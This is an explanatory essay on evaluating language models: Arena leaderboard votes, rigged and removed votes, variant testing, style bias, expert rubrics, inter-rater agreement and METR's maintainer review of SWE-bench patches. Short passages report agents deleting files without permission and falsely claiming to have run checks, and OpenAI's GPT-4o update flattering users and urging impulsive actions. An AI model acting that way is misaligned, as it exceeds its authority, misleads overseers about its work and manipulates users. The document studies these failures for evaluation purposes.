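More than 1,000 prompts consisted only of a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies were often almost the same, yet visitors picked a winner 79% of the time. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a sign of arbitrary choices, though some visitors may have liked one reply better. Greetings made up less than 1% of the prompts, so even if all these votes were random, they would barely change the ratings. The finding matters more if visitors are equally casual about other requests. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones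 moved two models by up to five places.

Dishonest votes are a greater danger than careless ones because they all shift the ranking in the same direction. Huang and colleagues also cite work showing that a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. Hiding the models' names is only a partial defence, since an attacker can often recognise a model from its replies. In September 2025 Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

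### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues tested whether removing a very small share of honest votes could change which models come top. There are too many possible subsets of votes to try them all, so they began with the two models whose ratings were closest on either side of a cut-off, such as the one between first and second place. They estimated how much removing each vote would change the gap between the two ratings. They then removed the votes that did most to keep the higher-rated model ahead and refitted all the ratings.

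The refit confirms every reversal they report. The search can miss others, so the true number of votes needed may be smaller.

| Source of votes | Removed to change first place | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
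| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench (expert judges) | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview into first place, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three swapped the models in fifth and sixth place. In the two votes that decided first place, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these have a large effect in the Bradley–Terry model. If a language model has a 90% chance of winning, one loss pulls its rating down nine times as strongly as one win pushes it up.

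The figure of 0.003% makes the result sound more alarming than it is. Huang and colleagues looked for the most damaging votes to remove, and losing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The two leaders were also versions of the same model with nearly equal ratings, and any method will have trouble separating a near tie. Still, a developer who advertises first place based on such a gap is relying on a lead that removing two well-chosen votes can reverse. Confidence intervals don't entirely solve this, because Huang and colleagues found leaderboards where one model was alone in first place even after allowing for uncertainty, but lost that position when they removed a small fraction of the votes.

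They suggest that MT-bench was sturdier because it used expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. It also compared only six models, and the leaders, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, may have been further apart. The study can't separate these explanations. Replacing people with a model judge made no consistent difference. With a model judge, changing first place on Chatbot Arena took nine votes out of 49,938.

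### Entering many variants

A developer who enters several variants of a model and publishes only the best result can expect a higher rating from luck alone. Suppose ten variants are equally good, with a true rating of 1,300, and each gets 1,000 votes, not counting ties. The standard error of each rating is about 11 points. The highest of the ten ratings is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true one, so the developer can expect to publish a rating of about 1,317. With 27 variants, the expected gain is about 2 standard errors, or 22 points.

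If the organiser discards the test votes and collects fresh ones on the winning variant, its expected rating returns to 1,300. If the organiser instead pools the 1,000 test votes with 3,000 fresh ones, about 4 points of the 17-point gain remain.

Variants usually differ, so the developer may pick one that voters really prefer. Fresh votes won't remove that advantage, and they shouldn't if the ranking is supposed to measure what voters prefer. But the developer may have found a tone or layout that wins votes on the site without helping anyone who uses the model elsewhere.

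### Llama 4 and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised its second place on Arena's leaderboard. The ranked model was an "experimental" chat version, different from the one people could download. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, changed its rules and added the downloadable version, which entered in 32nd place.

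Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the release. It also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. In one experiment, increasing the amount of Arena data in a model's training mixture raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%.

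Arena replied that the paper contained factual errors, and that running more tests for one developer didn't amount to treating another unfairly. It still allows private testing. Its current rules let a developer test several variants before release, see the results privately and withdraw a variant at any time. Nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. Arena also gives developers conversation data from their private tests to help improve their models, so a company that tests ten variants gets more data to learn from and more chances of a lucky score.

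Arena has tightened other rules. Since September 2025, it has labelled scores from votes cast before a model's release "preliminary" until enough fresh votes come in. A developer that wants a score published when its model gets an early release on the site must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make that model generally available within two weeks. These rules address the Llama 4 problem directly, but they address lucky scores only after a delay, during which the developer can still use the preliminary score in its launch publicity.

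The rules don't stop a developer from training a model specifically to win votes. In October 2026 Arena described a training method that used 5 million votes from its site, together with written criteria, to improve image generators. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's live ranking. People may well prefer its pictures, in which case the ranking accurately reflects their preferences. But the model's new position is weaker evidence about any quality that voters don't notice.

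### Agents, checks and customers

In 2026 Arena added several rankings that aren't based on choices between two replies. In July it began showing *AutoEval* scores, automatic ratings that give a new model a position while human votes accumulate. The same month it added an optional ranking that gives 25% of the weight to factual accuracy. To compare accuracy, Arena extracts the checkable claims from a sample of replies, uses search programs to estimate the probability that each is true, and counts the reply with the higher average probability as the winner. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as the weight on accuracy increases.

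The largest change concerns agents. In Agent Mode, visitors hand over whole jobs, such as building a website or analysing a spreadsheet, and Arena recorded 160,480 of these tasks in a single week. Comparing two finished jobs side by side would take a visitor a long time. Arena instead assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. Its first agent ranking, in June 2026, averaged five measures:

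- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's praise outnumbered their complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake when the user pointed it out
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

For each measure, Arena compares a model's sessions with the average over all models. If users confirm success in 72% of one model's tasks, and the average is 65%, the model scores 7 points above average. Random assignment is important because users who chose their own model might save the hardest jobs for the strongest one, which would lower its success rate.

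The first two measures still depend on the user's opinion, while the last is close to an ordinary check. All of them need careful definition. The third measure originally counted only what an agent did after a correction, so an agent that got things right the first time earned no credit. Arena changed it in September. In October it replaced the fourth measure with the rate of failed commands, because the old version left out sessions without failures. Many models moved in the ranking as a result, although their behaviour had not changed.

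On 8 October 2026 Arena introduced the *Alignment Index*, which covers 27 models and 90,000 agent sessions. It measures how often agents take unauthorized actions, attribute statements to the wrong source, or pretend to have finished a task. Arena found agents that deleted files without permission and agents that claimed to have run checks they never ran. A visitor voting on two finished loan pages would probably miss both kinds of failure.

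Arena has meanwhile become a large business with a commercial interest in the companies it ranks. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations, based on its users' feedback, to AI developers and other companies. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) attributes Arena's annualized revenue of $100 million in June 2026 to this service. That revenue had been $30 million in January, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). In October investors put in another $200 million and valued the company at $3.1 billion.

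Arena depends on income from developers while also deciding how they may test their models, which votes to discard and how to define each measure. None of this shows that a customer can buy a better rank, and Arena would have little to sell if people stopped trusting its rankings. Outsiders can check part of its work by running its published rating program on the votes it has released. This doesn't let them examine the votes that Arena keeps private or count the variants that a developer tested and withdrew.

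## What voters and people judging by eye reward

Many people choose a model without looking at a leaderboard. They try a few requests on two models, read one reply from each with the models' names in view, and decide which they like better. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers from social media, nearly all of them technical. They found that 82% had tested models informally. Most said they looked for correctness (92%) and clarity (59%), and 86% had found that a model felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested.

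The main weakness of such a test is its small size. If two models are equally good, a given one will still win at least four of five comparisons about 19% of the time. A tester with no favourite beforehand could be misled by such a result for either model, so the chance of a false impression is about 38%. The test can also miss a real difference, since a model that would win 60% of comparisons in the long run loses the majority of five about 32% of the time. With twenty comparisons, the chance that either of two equal models wins 15 or more is only about 4%.

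### Pelicans and otters

Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, asks each major new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. In an April 2026 blog post, Willison preferred the pelican from a small Alibaba model running on a laptop to the one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which got the shape of the bicycle frame wrong in two attempts. The Alibaba model also won with a flamingo on a unicycle, partly because the drawing's code contained a comment, not visible in the picture, about the flamingo's sunglasses.

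Willison very much doubts that the laptop model is the more useful of the two, and writes that the test has "always been meant as a joke". Until then, models that drew better pelicans had mostly been more useful too.

In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, on One Useful Thing, the business-school professor Ethan Mollick describes similar tests, such as asking for an otter on a plane. One prompt asks for a paragraph about someone who has 47 words left to speak in their life and is holding their newborn child. Mollick admires Claude 4.5 Sonnet's writing, which is a matter of taste, and notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro got the word count wrong, which anyone can check. He warns that models answer differently every time and that the method relies on feelings. Such tests may be enough for a person choosing a model for daily use, but he advises organisations to use realistic tasks, repeated runs and expert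 assessment.

A few changes make an informal test much stronger, though each leaves some faults in place.

| Change | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the models' names | Favouring a model for its reputation | Styles that a judge recognizes; a liking for length or polish |
| Get several outputs per prompt | One lucky or unlucky output | Prompts that happen to suit one model |
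| Fix the prompts in advance | Adding or dropping prompts after seeing the results | Prompts unlike the ones people will really use |
| Add more judges | Dependence on one person's taste | Tastes that the judges share; errors that none of them checks for |

People often ask whether companies train their models to draw pelicans. *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (Willison, 2025) argued that a company that did so would get caught, because its models would draw other animals on other vehicles noticeably worse. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) tested this with eight animals and six vehicles. Seven models drew each of the 48 combinations three times, and a model judge scored the 1,008 drawings out of five. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48, and no model drew it significantly better than its other drawings would predict.

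The margin of error was about 0.6 points, so Castillo could have missed a smaller advantage. Castillo also didn't check whether the judge would give the same drawing the same score twice. Still, the experiment cost only about $80, so a more careful version of an informal test need not be expensive.

### Votes and correct answers

Arena hides the models' names from voters and collects votes from a great many people and prompts. This removes much of the effect of chance on the results, but not the effect of any tendency the voters share, such as a willingness to overlook errors.

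Jung and colleagues tested whether voters favour correct replies, using mathematics prompts with one definite answer. Two language models marked each reply right or wrong, and the researchers kept the 2,143 comparisons on which the models agreed. In 23% of these, or about 490, only one reply was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. In another 67%, both replies were correct, but voters picked a winner in 56% of those comparisons.

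The study doesn't break down the other 26% of votes in the first group into ties and votes for the wrong answer. Ties were common across the data, so they could account for much of that 26%. Some votes did go to wrong answers, for example on discounts, taxes and square roots, where a voter might have to redo the calculation to notice the mistake. A voter might have to do the same to check a loan repayment.

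A voter can reasonably prefer one of two correct answers, because it may explain the method better. A language model labelled 50% of the winning replies concise and 48% elaborate, so voters didn't always reward the same style.

*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Scoring several qualities separately made model judges better at assessing factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations.

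*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how much accuracy counts compared with length, formatting and other features, using 115,396 English-language votes cast on Arena in 2024 and 2025. A model judge scored each reply's accuracy from 0 to 10.

Their statistical model gives each reply a total, V. It adds an amount for each feature, such as length or a table, and for the language model that wrote the reply, and subtracts a penalty for inaccuracy. If a voter doesn't reject both replies, the chance of choosing A over B is

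1 / (1 + e^(V_B − V_A)).

The study fits these amounts to the votes and, like Arena, counts a tie as half a win for each reply. The table below shows how often a perfectly accurate reply beats an otherwise identical but less accurate one, for a voter with average tastes and an average prompt.

| Accuracy of the other reply | Penalty | Perfect reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 | 0.13 | 53% |
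| 7 out of 10 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 out of 10 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 out of 10 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 out of 10 | 2.9 | 95% |

Accuracy has the largest effect in the model, but voters mainly punish serious errors. A perfect reply beats one that scores 7, which allows a minor error or an unsupported claim, only 57% of the time. A reply one standard deviation longer than an otherwise identical one wins 60% of the time. A reply that much longer with a minor error would therefore beat a shorter perfect one about 52% of the time.

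These figures may understate how much voters care about accuracy, because the model judge makes mistakes. A second judge put 81% of replies in the same broad band (low, middle or high), but agreed on only 46% of those the first had put in the middle. If the scores are partly random, votes will correlate with them less strongly than with true accuracy. Voters may also want a correct answer but be unable to recognize it.

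The same caution applies to the estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight. Fradkin and colleagues assumed that nobody prefers inaccurate replies. Without that assumption, the data fit equally well if 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate ones. Mistakes in judging replies may explain part of either figure, so the estimate doesn't establish that 16% of users don't care whether an answer is true.

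Fradkin and colleagues also had nine models answer 497 prompts five times each. For a voter with average tastes, the value of one model's replies to the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.56, close to the 0.54 for the models' real advantages on particular prompts. When someone compares one reply from each model, the difference they see therefore reflects luck about as much as how well the models handle that prompt.

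### Length, bold type and vocabulary

The French government runs Compar:IA, a voting site similar to Arena. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes from the site, leaving out ties. They estimated the effect of each feature of a reply while controlling for the other features and for which models wrote the replies. One standard deviation more bold type went with 11% higher odds of winning, compared with 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary.

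If two replies are otherwise evenly matched, an 11% increase in the odds means the reply with more bold type wins 52.6% of the time. That hardly matters in one vote, but a model that uses more bold type in every reply may gain this advantage in every comparison.

Length mattered far more when replies were short. An extra standard deviation of length went with about 45% higher odds of winning among shorter replies and 6% among longer ones. Perhaps the first few extra sentences are more often useful than later ones. Bold type mattered less in longer conversations, where the increase in the odds was 3%, compared with 16% after a single exchange. Voters may rely less on appearance once they have read more, but those who choose to continue may also differ from those who stop.

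People may not know which features they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used data from late 2023 on 1,396 people, who first rated the importance of several qualities and then rated models' replies. On average, they rated helpfulness and factual accuracy nearly 90 out of 100 for importance. But among replies to the same prompt, length was the feature most strongly associated with their ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100, compared with 3.7 for relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. Participants also tended to see longer replies as more factual and informative.

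People may often have been right to prefer longer replies. The median reply was only 57 words, so a longer one could easily contain more information. The study didn't measure whether replies were true. The closest it came was counting numbers and capitalized words, so it can't show that people preferred length to truth.

Stated priorities were somewhat informative. People who said they cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong in it. Concrete comments were more helpful for predicting the effect of length. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. A lender will probably learn more about what customers like in a loan page by asking them to comment on two actual pages than by asking how much they value clarity.

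### Differences in taste

An average preference can hide a large minority with the opposite taste. In Fradkin and colleagues' estimates, a table adds 0.16 to a reply's value for the average user, which gives it a 54% chance of beating the same reply without one. But this added value varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.78. If tastes follow a bell curve, as Fradkin and colleagues assume, 42% of users would rather have no table. By the same calculation, 46% dislike emoji, but only 9% prefer shorter replies.

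These differences can change which model is best for a given person. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average value of ten models, but another model was better for 53% of simulated users.

Some differences in taste have little to do with the choice of model. When Fradkin and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro up to four plain instructions, such as a request for concise answers or tables, they estimated that the intended user would prefer its replies to its ordinary ones 68% of the time. For the average user, the estimate was 49%. Links accounted for 42% of the gain, and the estimates count a link in a reply's favor even if it doesn't work. A company whose customers like tables can ask its current model for them, so a vote won by a table is weak evidence for switching models.

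All these estimates assume that each person's tastes are stable, but the analysis doesn't track voters from one vote to the next. It therefore can't distinguish voters with fixed, opposing tastes from voters who each want a table one day and not the next. Serving each user a different model would help much less in the second case.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. With Bradley–Terry ratings, the correlation between a user's ranking and the overall one averaged only 0.04. They take this as strong evidence that the overall ranking fails most users.

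Chance could explain much of the disagreement, though. The study covered 20 models, so a user who cast 25 votes would see each model two or three times on average. Rankings based on so few votes would often disagree even if everyone had the same tastes. A second rating method, applied to the same votes, gave an average correlation of 0.43, which also suggests that the individual Bradley–Terry rankings are unstable. The researchers could separate taste from noise by splitting each user's votes in half and checking whether the two rankings agree.

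People also differ in what they ask. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote programming exercises to suit imagined users, such as a beginner or a researcher, and had language models compare replies from each user's point of view. When the judge took a beginner's point of view, one model won 3% of its comparisons against another on the original exercises and 77% on the personalized ones. It won 6% when the exercises were reworded without being personalized. Real beginners might choose differently from a language model playing the part.

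### Adjusting a ranking for style

Arena can estimate how its ranking would look if all replies had the same length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe the method, which adds the difference in style to the formula that turns votes into ratings. With length alone, the formula is

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γz,

where the log-odds are the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. The β terms measure how strongly voters prefer each model apart from length, and γ is the effect of length. The difference in length is

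z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra words count more in a short reply than in a long one. Because every model has its own β, the program can estimate γ from how a model's results change when its replies are longer or shorter than usual relative to its opponents'.

Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B, which gives it a lead of 70 rating points. A's replies are always 600 words long and B's are always 400, so z is 0.2. If γ, estimated from votes involving other models, is 1, then length accounts for 0.2 of the log-odds of 0.405. The remaining 0.205 corresponds to a lead of about 36 points, so we would expect A to win 55% of votes if the replies were equally long.

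Such adjustments can move models many places in the rankings. When Li and colleagues first applied one, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Arena later tried adding emoji and tone to the adjustment, and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that had caused the dispute in April 2025 was among the models that fell. In the French data, a full adjustment for formatting, length and language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

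The regression can't show whether the adjusted ranking is a better measure of quality. Longer replies may win more often because padding impresses voters or because the replies contain a step that readers need. The votes and lengths could be the same in both cases, so the regression would make the same correction, whether that removes a bias or penalizes a model for being helpful. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of a worked explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better.

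Zilinskas and colleagues checked their rankings against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. For 38 models, the rank correlation was 0.72 before any adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. These figures provide no evidence that adjustment brings the rankings closer to technical ability, though the index may not cover everything that makes a reply good.

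An experiment could settle part of the question by showing voters the same reply with or without bold type, chosen at random. If the bold version won more often, formatting would have influenced the votes. But bold type may also help a reader find the monthly payment on a crowded page, in which case a vote for it rewards a real advantage. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also adjusts for loading time, which is easier to justify because loading time has no effect on the quality of the text.

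Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. The adjusted one is more relevant to a company that puts a model's answers into its own fixed template, while the original is more relevant to one that shows customers the answers unchanged.

### OpenAI's flattering update

Rewarding a model for winning approval can make it worse. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

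In this kind of training, a model writes replies and the developer adjusts it to favour those that score well on a set of reward signals. For the update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before its release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who informally try out each model for the company said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none had explicitly flagged flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

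In this case, a few people's informal impressions were a better warning than a trial with users. The trial may have measured approval correctly, since people enjoy flattery, but approval was poor evidence that the replies were good for users.

One success doesn't show how far to trust testers' impressions in general. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they often did, stopping a release every time would block many good updates. OpenAI promised to take testers' impressions more seriously, even when user trials look good, and to add tests for flattery, which could catch the problem without relying on a vague feeling.

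OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, pointed out that one default personality can't suit all 500 million weekly users. Giving users more choice would help those who dislike emoji, but it wouldn't solve flattery, because people who enjoy it could choose more of it.

### When liking is the point

An evaluator of tone, visual design or fiction wants to know, in large part, whether people like the result. If two loan pages both calculate correctly and most of a lender's customers find one more inviting, their preference isn't a mistake that a better test would correct.

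Style is sometimes part of the task, so it can be wrong to treat it as a distraction. In Arena's votes, very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena suggests reflects prompts such as "Roast me". A polite reply to that prompt fails at the task, and adjusting the ranking for tone could remove some of the credit that a suitably rude reply deserves.

The votes still have to come from the intended audience, and voters have to see enough of the work to judge it. Software developers may admire a dense loan page that first-time buyers find alarming. A reader who compares two opening paragraphs judges only a first impression and may tire of the winning style by the third chapter, so an evaluator who wants to know whether people enjoy a whole story has to let them finish it before they vote.

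Showing readers the writing reveals their tastes better than asking about them beforehand. *LiteraryTaste*, a study cited by Chen and colleagues, had 60 readers describe what they liked to read and then choose between 100 pairs of creative texts. The descriptions were of limited use in modelling the choices.

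## Expert review against written criteria

A vote shows which loan page people like. A lender may also want to know whether the page is well designed. There is no single correct page, but a designer can give reasons for preferring one, and another designer can check those reasons. To judge the design, the evaluator first runs automatic tests on everything they can settle. Qualified people then judge the rest against criteria written in advance, without knowing which model made which page.

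### Splitting off what can be tested

Much of what people call good design is testable. For the loan page, a script can check at least four requirements.

| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| The payment is right | Enter several hundred loans and compare the results with the reference implementation |
| Every button works | Press each one in a browser and check what changes |
| Nothing overflows | Open the page at several screen widths and look for text or boxes that run past the edge |
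| The text stands out from its background | Calculate the contrast, which must be at least 4.5 to 1 |

The contrast limit comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, which apply it to text of ordinary size. The contrast between two colours is

(L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05),

where L₁ is the luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Black on white has a contrast of 21. On a white page, grey text at level 118 out of 255 has a contrast of 4.54 and passes, while level 119 has 4.48 and fails. Hardly anyone could see the difference, so the exact cut-off is arbitrary, but every evaluator who applies it will reach the same verdict.

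The evaluator should decide beforehand whether a failed test disqualifies a page or appears as a separate result. Otherwise a beautiful page with the wrong payment could win on its average score.

Faults that a script could find also affect experts' judgements. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), professionals compared documents made by models with documents made by people. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. The researchers then instructed the model to convert its files to images and check them for cut-off or overlapping text. The squares disappeared, the share of slide decks with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The instructions also asked for correct and concise work, which may explain some of the gain in win rate.

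Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes a benchmark of 91 office tasks, such as financial models and board presentations. Pass-or-fail checks test whether a model used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Separate comparisons with another model's work measure the quality of the analysis and presentation. At the launch in June 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, passed every check on only 3% of tasks.

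A model's overall rating can rise even when it gets worse at one part of the work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 90 points above its predecessor overall. It did better on the checks and the analysis but worse on presentation, so the old model might have been the better choice for a company that mainly needs attractive slides.

### Running the review

The judges' qualifications should match the criteria. For the loan page, the evaluator might recruit two interface designers, who can judge whether the layout draws attention to the payment, and a mortgage adviser, who can judge whether the explanation of interest is misleading.

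The evaluator and the judges should write the criteria before anyone sees the pages. A judge who has already admired a page with a chart may decide that a good page needs a chart. A short rubric for the loan page might be:

- 3 points if the monthly payment is the most prominent figure on the page
- 2 points if a first-time buyer could tell what to enter in each box without help
- 2 points if the page explains that the result is an estimate
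- minus 3 points if the page implies that the lender has approved the loan

The second criterion still leaves room for opinion, so the evaluator should try the rubric on a few pages outside the test and add examples of what earns two points, one or none. After that, the rubric's wording should stay fixed. If a judge later notices a serious fault that the rubric doesn't mention, the evaluator can record it separately for every page.

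The evaluator hides authorship by removing the models' names, showing every page in the same browser window and shuffling the order. The content may still reveal who made it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The evaluator can test the blinding by asking the judges at the end to guess who made each page, and it has failed if they do much better than chance.

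Some of the pages should be known-good controls, such as the bank's established calculator, to show how severe the judges are. Known-bad controls, such as a page with a deliberately misleading explanation of interest, are also useful because they show whether the judges read the explanations.

Several judges should score each page alone before they discuss it. This takes a lot of the judges' time. GDPval collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

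The evaluator should publish each judge's scores and reasons along with the averages. A page that every judge scores five out of seven has the same average as one that half the judges score seven and half score three, but the lender would want to know why the judges disagreed about the second page. The criterion may be vague, or some judges may have found a fault that the others missed.

### Agreement beyond chance

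Suppose two designers each accept or reject 100 loan pages.

| | Designer B accepts | Designer B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Designer A accepts | 48 | 12 |
| Designer A rejects | 12 | 28 |

Each accepts 60%, and they agree on 76%. They would agree on some pages even if they decided at random. With acceptance rates of 60%, both would accept 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and both would reject 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so chance alone would give 52% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges cover:

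κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With only 100 pages, a kappa of 0.5 has a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.67.

The same 76% agreement can be little better than chance. If each designer accepted 85% of the pages, chance agreement would be 74.5%, and kappa would be 0.06. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), three language models sorted a medical benchmark's criteria into factual, procedural and evaluative ones. The models agreed 80% of the time, but chance agreement was 65%, so kappa (in a version for more than two judges) was about 0.43.

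Kappa can be low even when two judges are careful. If nearly all the pages are good, both judges will accept nearly all of them, and a few disagreements about borderline pages will lower kappa. The evaluator should therefore also report the raw agreement and the acceptance rates.

### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study in which software maintainers reviewed models' repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes to merge into a project's software. Earlier audits had found that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct repairs, but METR mainly wanted to know whether repairs that pass the tests are good enough to use.

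METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. These three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes to the code, by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to look for false rejections.

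METR also included 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. They also gave the main reason for any rejection and estimated how close the patch was to being acceptable. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, because the models had not been told to write proper ones.

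The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. The percentages below are average rates derived from the two gaps that METR reports.

| Average over five models | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
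| Relative to the human patches | 58% | 34% | 24 points |

These figures count every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would have rejected. The maintainers reviewed 31 of the failed patches, and their findings support this assumption, although METR had not chosen the patches at random. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the maintainers found a valid patch for only one task.

METR sorted the main reasons for rejection into poor code quality, damage to other parts of the software, and failure to fix the reported fault. Repairs rejected for either of the last two reasons had passed the tests when they should have failed. Those rejected for poor code quality may have worked but been too long or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests didn't measure.

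The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the fault. Claude Opus 4 turned many failed attempts into patches whose only problem was code quality, so its acceptance rate hardly rose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly by writing better code, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

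METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The study covers only one benchmark and one way of running the models, and newer models may do better. The maintainers lacked the automatic checks they normally rely on, and may have recognized some human patches because these were already part of their software.

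The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap could reflect the project's standards or that maintainer's severity. METR found some evidence that test scores were improving about 10 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had been the best at their release.

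### When experts reject accepted work

The projects had merged all 47 human patches, but the maintainers rejected about 15 of them. On average, the maintainers rated the 47 patches 90% of the way to acceptable, and about 85% of the patches were rated at least 80%. Experienced reviewers apparently agreed that most of the work was nearly finished, but often disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions about the final details.

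This doesn't prove that the maintainers were inconsistent. Somebody else may have approved the original patch, or the project's standards may have risen since. METR paid a bonus for reviews that other maintainers rated highly, which might have encouraged fault-finding. To separate inconsistency from severity, two maintainers would have to review the same patches independently, or one would have to review them twice. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between its two maintainers, so a kappa can't be calculated.

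Without the controls, readers would probably have blamed the models for the whole 35-point gap. But 47 controls give only a rough correction. The 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The adjusted gap would still be about 16 points if the true rate were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that the maintainers never accept a bad patch. They accepted about 40% of the models' patches that had passed the tests, which the adjustment raises to 59%. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the correction for an imperfect checker would give (0.40 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.32 − 0.10), or 52%. METR could have estimated how often maintainers accept bad patches by including known-bad controls, such as patches with a planted defect.

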